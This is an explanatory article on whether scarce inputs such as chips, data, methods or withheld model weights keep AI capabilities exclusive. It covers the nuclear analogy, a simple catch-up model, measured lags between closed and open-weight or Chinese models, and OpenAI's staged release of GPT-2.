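# Claims that a scarce input would keep AI capabilities exclusive, and how they have aged

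## What it means to say that an input keeps a capability exclusive

An exclusivity claim is a statement, made on a known date, that the lack of some input will keep others from an AI capability, either permanently or for a stated time. Companies, officials and analysts have made such claims since about 2017. The inputs have included a large private dataset, computing power, one generation of chips, a small pool of researchers and an unpublished method. Some of these claims underlie national policy. In October 2022, for example, the United States barred sales of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations, to slow China's technological and especially its military progress.

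### What goes into a model

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Outsiders can use a closed model only by sending requests to the developer's service.

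Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, count three technical inputs to this process: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". The data are the text, images and other material from which the network learns. The algorithms, or methods, are the network's design and the training procedure. Compute is the arithmetic that thousands of specialised chips perform in large data centres. Training compute is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations, in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. People are a fourth input, because they gather the data, devise the methods and keep the machines working.

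Running a trained model takes much less compute than training it. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, compared with tens of thousands for training. Serving millions of users takes many more chips than running one copy, and most AI compute across the industry goes to running models. But the main compute barrier is to training a model, and someone who has obtained a copy of the weights doesn't face it.

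Different inputs can be withheld at different points. An owner of data can keep it private or refuse to license it. A laboratory can decline to publish a method, though employees leave and rivals may discover it independently. Governments have a poor record of suppressing methods. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Governments can refuse visas to researchers, but civil liberties limit what else they may do to control people. Chips can be withheld at more points, including the factory, the export licence and the cloud company that rents out computing time.

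Access to the finished model can also be controlled. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) recounts that the company could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched the models off worldwide. Access matters partly because a rival that can query a model can collect its outputs and train another, usually weaker, model on them, which is called distillation.

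A chokepoint is an input or stage that few suppliers control, so that a government or company can deny it to others. Chips are the clearest case in AI. One manufacturer makes the large majority of the most advanced ones, and some steps in their production depend on a single company. By contrast, Sastry and colleagues cite between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive civilian goods that nuclear exporters police.

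### The nuclear model

Much of the thinking about AI chokepoints borrows from nuclear nonproliferation, the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an American plan of March 1946 for the international control of atomic energy, noted that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and treated further discoveries as unlikely to change this. High concentrations of uranium occur only under special geological conditions, so an international agency could own or lease the world's useful deposits, along with those of thorium, a related metal, as the report proposed.

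Mined uranium must be enriched before it can be used in a bomb, because less than 1% of it is the isotope that a uranium bomb needs. Enrichment concentrates that isotope and requires an industrial plant. So enriched uranium is scarce, physical and hard to make. It can also sometimes be detected. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran (IAEA, 2025).

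A near-monopoly on uranium slowed the Soviet bomb project but did not stop it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, set out to buy up the world's uranium through the Combined Development Trust. In December 1945 Groves (1945) reported that the Trust's countries controlled 97% of output from the countries then producing it. Russian ore was far inferior, and Groves thought it probably could not be brought into use "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". Stalin did disregard the costs. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), Soviet geologists searched the whole country, most of the early ore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and by 1948 there was enough for enrichment on an industrial scale. The first Soviet test followed in August 1949.

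Later experience weakens the model further. R. Scott Kemp of MIT studied the gas centrifuge, the most common route to enriched uranium. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reported that fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, because the necessary technology had not changed while states had become more capable. According to MIT News's account of the same work, existing controls would not have stopped them. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp adds that secret centrifuge programmes are enormously difficult to detect.

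Even with these corrections, enriched uranium is a better chokepoint than most of what goes into AI:

| Input | Scarce? | Physical? | Hard to make? | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Yes | Yes | Yes, though less so for today's states than in 1945 | Sometimes, from traces |
| Advanced AI chips | Yes | Yes | Extremely | Large data centres usually; chips crossing a border, hardly |
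| Data | Some private collections | No | Varies | No |
| Methods | Until publication or rediscovery | No | Hard to find, easy to copy | No |
| Skilled people | Yes | Yes, but free to leave | Years of training | Hard to count or compare |
| Finished weights | Until someone publishes or steals them | No | Very costly to train, nearly free to copy | No |

Only chips come close to keeping an AI capability exclusive. Sastry and colleagues argue for governing AI through compute because it is important to the most advanced models and has four properties: it is detectable, excludable (whoever holds the chips can shut others out), easy to quantify, and produced by a very concentrated supply chain. While one group is using a chip, no other group can use it, but any number of groups can use the same dataset or algorithm at once. Sastry and colleagues compare compute to uranium only as a side point,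 and call the comparison suggestive but imperfect. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing and is not the material being processed. It also emits no radiation that a port scanner could detect.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They argue that AI has no equivalent to enriched uranium, because the core techniques are widely known and adversaries can match leading models within months. Taken literally, this is too strong, because training one of the largest models takes a great many chips, which are physical goods just as uranium is. The argument is much stronger for finished models. Someone with a bomb design still needs fissile material, whereas a copy of the weights provides nearly the whole capability. Sastry and colleagues concede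 that published weights would let a person with moderate expertise bypass the compute that training required.

### The argument in five premises

Most exclusivity claims rest on the same argument, whichever input they name. Its premises are usually unstated, so it helps to write them out.

1. The capability needs the input, in some minimum amount.
2. Few groups hold the input in that amount.
3. Those who hold it can keep others from getting it.
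4. Nothing else will do in its place.
5. The amount needed does not fall, and the supply open to others does not grow, to the point where the two meet.

If all five premises are true, the capability stays exclusive. Public argument tends to focus on the second and third, which are about scarcity and control. The fifth is easy to overlook because it is about rates of change rather than the situation when the claim is made.

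Controlling a scarce input keeps a capability exclusive only while rivals have less of the input than the capability requires, and that requirement can fall. Suppose that training a model with a certain capability takes 100,000 advanced chips running for three months, and no other hardware will do. One company has 100,000 chips. Its only rival has 10,000, and a perfectly enforced export ban stops it from ever getting more. The first company has a monopoly at the start. But researchers keep improving the methods, which both companies can use, and the number of chips needed halves each year. It falls to 50,000 after one year, 25,000 after two, 12,500 after three and 6,250 after four, so the rival's 10,000 chips become enough after about three years and four months.

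In general, let R be the ratio of the amount needed to the rival's supply at the start. Let e be the factor by which the need shrinks each year, and g the factor by which the rival's supply grows. The rival arrives after T years, where

T = log R / log (e × g).

In the example R is 10, e is 2 and g is 1. If the ban leaks, or the rival learns to make chips, and its stock grows by half each year, g becomes 1.5 and T drops to 2.1 years. If e × g is exactly 1, the gap never closes and the claim of permanence is correct. Because T depends on the logarithm of R, a rival that starts a hundred times short instead of ten times needs only twice as long. How long exclusivity lasts therefore depends less on the size of the gap at the announcement than on the two rates.

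A yearly halving is a reasonable assumption. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. At that pace, the rival in the example would reach the capability in two and a half years. Such a fall, in compute or money, is called an efficiency gain. Pilz and colleagues attribute the fall in cost to two trends: each year a dollar buys more computation, and the same amount of computation yields a better model.

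The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has stayed roughly the same. The IAEA still uses the "significant quantity" it published in 1980, which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the useful isotope, in highly enriched form. The unchanged figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because, as Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, lowering the figures would oblige an underfunded agency to inspect more often, and the US Department of Energy already uses half the IAEA's number for plutonium. Still, nobody suggests that the requirement halves every year. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner imagines a world in which it did, where inspectors would begin with mines and enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

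### Denial and lead

After three years and four months, the invented company has lost its monopoly but kept its advantage. The better methods that let the rival reach the old capability with 10,000 chips also work on the company's own 100,000, which now do what a million would have done at the start. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the spread of a fixed capability the access effect and the biggest spender's move to new capabilities the performance effect.

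Three claims that are often confused can therefore turn out differently: that nobody else will ever reach this level, that others will need a stated number of years, and that we will stay ahead. All three were made about the atomic bomb. According to War on the Rocks, President Truman thought the Soviet Union would "never" match the American achievement, Groves predicted it would take 20 years, and US intelligence agencies thought 1953 most probable. Groves's uranium report instead concerned the "dominant position" of the Trust's countries. The Soviet test of August 1949 proved the forecasts by Truman, Groves and the agencies wrong. It did not show who was ahead, because the Soviet Union did not yet have a stockpile.

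Behind these statements lie two different goals. Denial means keeping a given level of capability away from others altogether; a claim that rivals need five years supports denial for five years and no longer. Lead means staying ahead of others, whatever level they reach. For lead, the thing to watch is the frontier, the most capable models in existence at a given date. (The public frontier counts released models only, and developers may hold stronger ones back.)

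Toner draws nearly the same line, between "fixed-capability targets" and "frontier targets", and whether a policy makes sense depends on which one it is meant to address. People who fear that a model could help a novice engineer smallpox will get little reassurance from a better model in someone else's data centre. Export controls on chips can't stop a person with eight of them in a basement. They could more realistically reduce the number of groups able to assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that a frontier model may need. Governments have not always chosen between the two goals. Toner told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there has been "very little clarity and very little agreement" on the goal of the American chip controls.

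Denying others a capability for a limited time can still be useful. Toner calls the interval between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability the adaptation buffer, a period in which to build defences. Heim and Pilz note that followers catch up where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and there has been almost no room for improvement since. However, a leader that keeps its best methods secret may pull further ahead than the simple model implies.

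### Grading a claim

A fair check of an exclusivity claim needs its date, the input it names, the capability, the predicted duration and the outcome. The outcome is judged by comparing the prediction with the lag, which is the time between the first model to reach a level of capability and the first model from another group to match it. A single match refutes a claim that no other group will ever have the capability, but the lack of a match so far does not prove it. Testing a claim to a lasting lead requires comparing each side's best models at the later date, because the leading group may have a better model by the time others match its old one. If the speaker gave no duration, the lag is still worth recording, but there is no forecast to mark right or wrong.

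The entry for capability is the hardest to fill in. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, calls this the problem of specification. Forecasters of the late 1940s kept saying that the Soviet Union would "have the bomb" in five years, and they variously meant the basic knowledge, a working reactor, a first test, a stockpile or a weapon that could reach America. People who said five years in 1945 said it again in 1947 and 1949, each time counting from the present, so each forecast has to be measured from the day it was made. Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that a secret Soviet effort would probably take 15 to 20 years, an estimate he based largely on the weakness of Soviet industry, but the first test came three years and nine months later.

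Gordin notes, however, that the obstacles Groves named, including uranium and industry, were the ones that slowed the Soviet project most. The physicists who gave shorter estimates came closer to the date without having understood the obstacles any better. A forecast about AI can likewise be right about the bottleneck but badly wrong about the timing, so the two should be judged separately.

Forecasts about scarce technology can also overestimate how widely it will spread. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) quotes President Kennedy saying in March 1963 that the world might have "15 or 20 or 25" nuclear nations in the 1970s. In 2018 there were nine, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that many experts credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty for this. If they are right, the forecast failed partly because governments acted on the fear behind it.

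## How long exclusivity lasts, and how the lag is measured

Several organisations now measure how long the capabilities of general-purpose language models stay exclusive, and most of their figures for 2025 and 2026 lie between three and eight months. They compare open-weight models with closed ones, or Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons are now nearly the same, because the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. The strongest closed models come from three American companies: OpenAI (the GPT series), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude, whose versions include Sonnet, Opus, Fable and Mythos).

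### Months behind and points behind

On a graph of capability against time, the best closed models and the best open-weight models form two rising lines. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag in months, and the vertical distance is the gap in score on a given day. The lag matters most for judging whether others can be denied a capability, while the gap in score matters most for judging how far ahead the leaders are.

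The leaders' speed connects the two. If the leaders gain v points a month and the followers are L months behind, the gap in score G is roughly

G = v × L.

Suppose the leaders gain one point a month and the followers are six months behind, a gap of six points. The leaders then speed up to three points a month, while the followers cut their lag to four months. The gap is now 12 points, so the followers trail by more points even though they match the leaders' scores sooner. If the leaders slow down, the gap in points can shrink while the lag grows.

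An open model can be only a few months behind closed models and still score several points below the best one. In June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that a closed model had first reached that score 3.4 months earlier, a short lag by past standards. But the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

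Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives figures from Bloomberg Intelligence: 6% in June 2026, 9% in May, and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%. Converting these percentages into months requires knowing how fast scores were rising. The percentages also shrink automatically when both sides approach the maximum score on a test.

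### From many tests to one number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. No single benchmark works for measuring a lag over several years, because a test hard enough for the models of 2026 leaves those of 2023 bunched near the bottom, and a test from 2023 is now too easy. The usual remedy is item response theory (IRT), which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. It was developed for human exams. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the exam questions. Model i has an ability θᵢ, task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

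p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds at it half the time. A computer searches for the ability and difficulty values that best reproduce the table of results. A model doesn't have to take every test. For example, CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on one hacking benchmark from a sample of the benchmark's tasks.

CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 in spring 2026 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time. On an easy task that GPT-5.5 solves 99.9% of the time, DeepSeek's model should still succeed 98.6% of the time. The difference in ability is the same in both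 cases, so a benchmark full of easy tasks makes models of different ability look nearly the same.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, also fits one score to each model's results on many benchmarks. In the May 2026 version, the original GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 150, and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scored 158. Epoch estimates the uncertainty in these scores by randomly sampling the benchmark results with repeats, many times over, and recalculating every score each time.

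CAISI's formula assumes that one ability determines success on every task, so a model that is strong in science and weak at hacking gets a single middling score that describes it badly in both. The score also depends on which tests are included and how they are weighted. CAISI gave equal weight to five subject areas when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it fits a separate scale for cyber tasks, which involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

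### The measured lags

Most of the systematic figures come from Epoch AI, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Epoch collects its own in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. CAISI followed its DeepSeek test with CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and the British institute published AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* the same month. Their main results since October 2025 are:

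| Published | Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models on the ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months on average |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models on nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models on the ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models | 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
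| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models on cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models on photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models on cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's 2024 report put the open-weight lag at about a year, while the October 2025 estimate was 3.5 months. Much of the difference comes from a change of method, since the later figure is an average that starts in January 2023 and so includes the period the earlier report described. The rise to four months in May 2026 is also weak evidence of a real change, because four months is well inside the October estimate's 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

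The lag also varies widely around its average. By Epoch AI's count, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months. In the summer of 2024, however, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Because Meta is an American company, Llama helps explain why the Chinese lag has been longer than the open-weight lag. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, and that every model at the frontier has been American.

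CAISI's lag estimate of eight months and Epoch AI's of four, both published in May 2026, are more compatible than they look, because they count from different dates. Suppose a leader releases a model in January and a better one in May, and a rival matches the January model in August. CAISI would count from the release of the model that the rival matches, which gives seven months. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better. In the example, that date falls in May, just before the better model appeared, so the lag in August is three months. CAISI's method is the right one for grading an exclusivity claim, because the January model's capability was exclusive for seven months.

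Epoch also uses a lenient test for catching up, which an open-weight model passes if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculated scores. When Epoch required a strictly higher best estimate instead, the measured lag rose from four months to six.

Cyber ability is worth measuring separately because it is one of the capabilities governments most want to keep from attackers. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a 32-step network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from far fewer tests. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

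The British and American institutes jointly tested a stronger Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports its results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can, with partial credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But it did not achieve the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, for any of the 41 flaws. The most cyber-capable models achieved it for 20 on average.

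For judging whether the capability was denied to attackers, Kimi K3's zero is more informative than its 32%. The 32% suggests partial capability, but an attacker can't use an incomplete exploit. By contrast, Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack on the simulated network in one of its ten attempts. The best American models completed it in six or seven, and reached step 28.5 of 32 on average, against 17 for Kimi K3. That capability had stopped being exclusive by July, though the open-weight version was much less reliable and the network had no active defenders.

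About three months after the open-weight model Kimi K3 failed to produce any complete exploits for Chrome's engine, another open-weight model produced them for Firefox. Epoch AI reported in late October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases, before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. Because Firefox is a different target, this result does not show that GLM-5.3 matches the leaders' 20 out of 41.

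Exclusivity to a single company lasts even less time. Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. The two companies may have had something that others lacked, but neither had that level of capability to itself for more than a few weeks.

### One model, several lags

GLM-5.2 shows how far the answer depends on the test. CAISI's scores for it and for three American models, in per cent, include:

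| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions, public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairs to real software, public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language, unpublished | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench: building browser exploits, public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

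On GPQA, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 is level with Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released less than three weeks earlier. Based on this test alone, the lag would be practically zero. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 falls well short even of Opus 4.6, a February model that scored 60% when CAISI tested it in the spring. GLM-5.2 does about as well there as GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model that scored 41%.

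Different measures give different lags for the same model weights. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, which would put it at most two months behind. The lag is 3.4 months on the Artificial Analysis index, four on CAISI's cyber scale, six on CAISI's overall scale, and nearly seven on AISI's simulated network.

The length and difficulty of the work probably explain a good part of the contrast between GPQA and PortBench. PortBench requires a model to carry out a long piece of work, whereas GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions, and all four models score above 90% on it, which leaves little room for differences to show. Tuning probably explains some of the rest, since developers can tune a model to a public test but not to one they have never seen. Secrecy doesn't explain GLM-5.2's poor result on ExploitBench, which is public and also requires a long piece of work.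 CAISI found the same pattern in late 2025 using only public tests. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was within a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, but CAISI measured it at 40% on the hacking benchmark Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5.

### What distorts the figures

Tuning to public tests is still a problem, and the clearest evidence is DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's tests, some of them unpublished, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it could not have picked the ones that made the model look bad. DeepSeek's benchmark table suggested a smaller lag than its technical paper did. According to CFR, the American foreign-policy institute, the paper put V4 "approximately 3 to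 6 months" behind the frontier.

Epoch likewise notes that its four-month estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. gleech, a blog that examines Chinese models' scores, notes that 01.AI's Yi scored lower on fresh data. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis found that Kimi K3 might score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own combined measure, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. They attributed this partly to the better software around Fable.

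Testers can also overstate the lag if they don't get the best performance out of open-weight models. AISI made no special effort to get it and thinks that it slightly underestimated those models. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without it.

Unreleased models also distort measurements of the lag, because most comparisons cover only the best public models. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but CAISI tested it. GLM-5.2 was 36 points behind the best score on ExploitBench, and would have been 19 points behind if Mythos Preview had been left out. Neither figure includes models that no outside tester has seen.

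Release dates are also a poor stand-in for the dates on which companies finished training. If the leader waits d₁ months before release and the follower waits d₂, then

lag in training = lag in release + d₁ − d₂.

Release dates show when the public could first use a capability, but they understate the leader's technical lead whenever the leader waits longer than the follower to release. Cloutier and colleagues give 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. For Mythos, which they assume finished training in mid-February 2026, they count 114 days to the release of Fable. If a leader waited 114 days, and a follower waited one month and released four months after the leader, the follower finished training almost seven months after the leader did. This understatement doesn't explain why the measured lag has shortened, because the wait for GPT-4 was longer than the recent one.

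### Forecasts of the gap

Estimates made in early 2024 of the gap between American and Chinese models were much too large. Joe Tsai, chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, said that year that China's generative AI was at least two years behind (Fortune, 2024). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, put the American lead at two or three years. If Tsai had been right about the models themselves, no Chinese model would have equalled GPT-4, released in March 2023, before March 2025. By Epoch's count, DeepSeek-V2 did so in 2024. Both men may have had more in mind than benchmark scores, but as estimates of how long a capability would stay American, their figures were about double the longest Chinese lag Epoch has recorded since 2023, which is 14 months.

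RAND's April 2025 commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* made the opposite error, underestimating China's lag. It forecast that China would probably match American models within the year. China did not match them on the ECI, where its lag had never been shorter than four months. In November, CAISI found that the best Chinese model still trailed GPT-5, then three months old, on software and cyber tasks. RAND's broader argument was that a match on benchmarks would matter less than America's advantage in total computing power, and the incorrect forecast does not affect that argument.

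Forecasters inside the industry can have reasons to exaggerate. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Tang Jie of Zhipu, now Z.ai, warned that the gap might be widening. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) quotes one analyst who suspected the executives were lobbying Beijing to let them buy powerful American chips. Lin's forecast is about who will lead, and it can't be checked before 2029.

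Six months later, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute declared that China had caught up. Kimi K3 had just appeared, a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and its published scores seemed to support him. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 agreed that they did at face value, but concluded "not quite". The 0 out of 41 on ExploitBench came in the same month, and Epoch's cyber lag of six to seven months followed in October. Fedasiuk was right about a number of public benchmarks but wrong about cyber ability. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP, he also argued that the rivalry was moving from the models to the infrastructure for running them, where American export controls still slowed China down.

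Trend lines have been no more reliable. Around June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extrapolated the lag on the Artificial Analysis index, which had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not believe the result and repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, where the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other tests it had grown moderately.

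The evidence closest to the date weighs against a lag of zero. Besides Epoch's October figure, DeepSeek's researchers estimated that same month that the lag was roughly three to six months. The doubtful step in the projection was extending a trend line drawn through an index on which one kind of task had improved much faster than the rest.

Cloutier and colleagues also report that with each new era of models, open-weight developers take half as long to match the era's first closed model. Open-weight developers needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first model built to reason at length before answering, and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which opened the current era of models that act as agents. The halving depends on which model is chosen as the starting point. GPT-5.2 was released about two weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests. Matching it took six months, so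 if GPT-5.2 is used instead, the time fell by less than a third. With data from only three eras, the trend is weak evidence that the time will halve again.

The newest forecast, made late in November 2026 by Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* and by others, is for a longer lag of up to nine months. Nobody had measured this. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) traces the number to DeepSeek's researchers, who thought their lag of three to six months could grow to nine if they lost all access to the outputs of American models. Nine months would be only slightly longer than the lag CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

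Chinese AI development shows early signs of slowing, however. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, its next flagship. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its computing power abroad. Such delays lengthen the lag, which grows by a day for each day that the leaders' newer models remain unmatched.

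These lags also depend on what the leaders do. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a part that rests on China's own chips, people and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other routes. If the domestic part dominates, a six-month pause by American companies would use up a six-month lead, but if the American part dominates, the lead would outlast the pause because Chinese progress would slow too.

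## Withholding a finished model, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

The simplest way to keep an AI capability exclusive is to train a model and not share it. This argument doesn't depend on scarce chips or private data, because only the developer has the weights. But even if nobody steals or publishes the weights, the capability stops being exclusive once another group trains a model as good. Since 2019 there have been several chances to measure how long that takes.

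### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on about eight million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue an opening sentence with several paragraphs of passable prose. OpenAI described the method in a paper but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. At first it published only a version less than a tenth of the full size.

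OpenAI did not expect to keep GPT-2 exclusive for long. In its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, it acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, and promised to discuss it again in six months. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

By then a replica had been online for ten weeks. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, published OpenGPT-2, a model the same size as OpenAI's. They had rebuilt the dataset from OpenAI's description, adapted another group's code and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google gave them free. (The same job now costs less than $1,000.) The two models had similar perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word of text it has not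 seen, on most of the standard test sets.

They were the first to publish a replication, but others had made one earlier. OpenAI wrote in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced a replication in June and planned to release it, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. So for part of those six months, the public lacked the full model because several groups chose to withhold it, and a single group's decision to publish was enough to change that.

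Many researchers thought withholding GPT-2 was needlessly alarmist. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University called his response *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. Later events supported the critics' view of the danger. OpenAI reported in November that it had found no strong evidence of misuse, and no flood of GPT-2 propaganda followed the full release. The policy also hindered the wrong people, because a university group without $50,000 could not check OpenAI's results, while a propaganda agency with a modest budget could have trained its own copy.

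The kinder reading is that withholding GPT-2 was a low-stakes rehearsal. Little depended on the model commercially, so the nine-month delay did little harm, and OpenAI used the time to study the risks. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the output of each size of the model. The full model averaged 6.91 out of 10 and the next size down 6.72, which persuaded OpenAI that publishing the full version would add little risk. This comparison could influence the decision only because OpenAI released the model in stages. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, tested whether extremists could fine-tune the model to produce their own propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that identified the full model's text about 95% of the time.

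The view of the delay as a rehearsal holds up better. The delay allowed some study of the model before release instead of after it, but it did not keep such a model from anyone determined to have one.

### GPT-3 and the price of a copy

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. The model had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. This time OpenAI sold access through an online service and did not release the weights. It gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, few outsiders could run such a large model, and a service let the company cut off people who misused the model. OpenAI did not predict how long others would need to build a comparable model.

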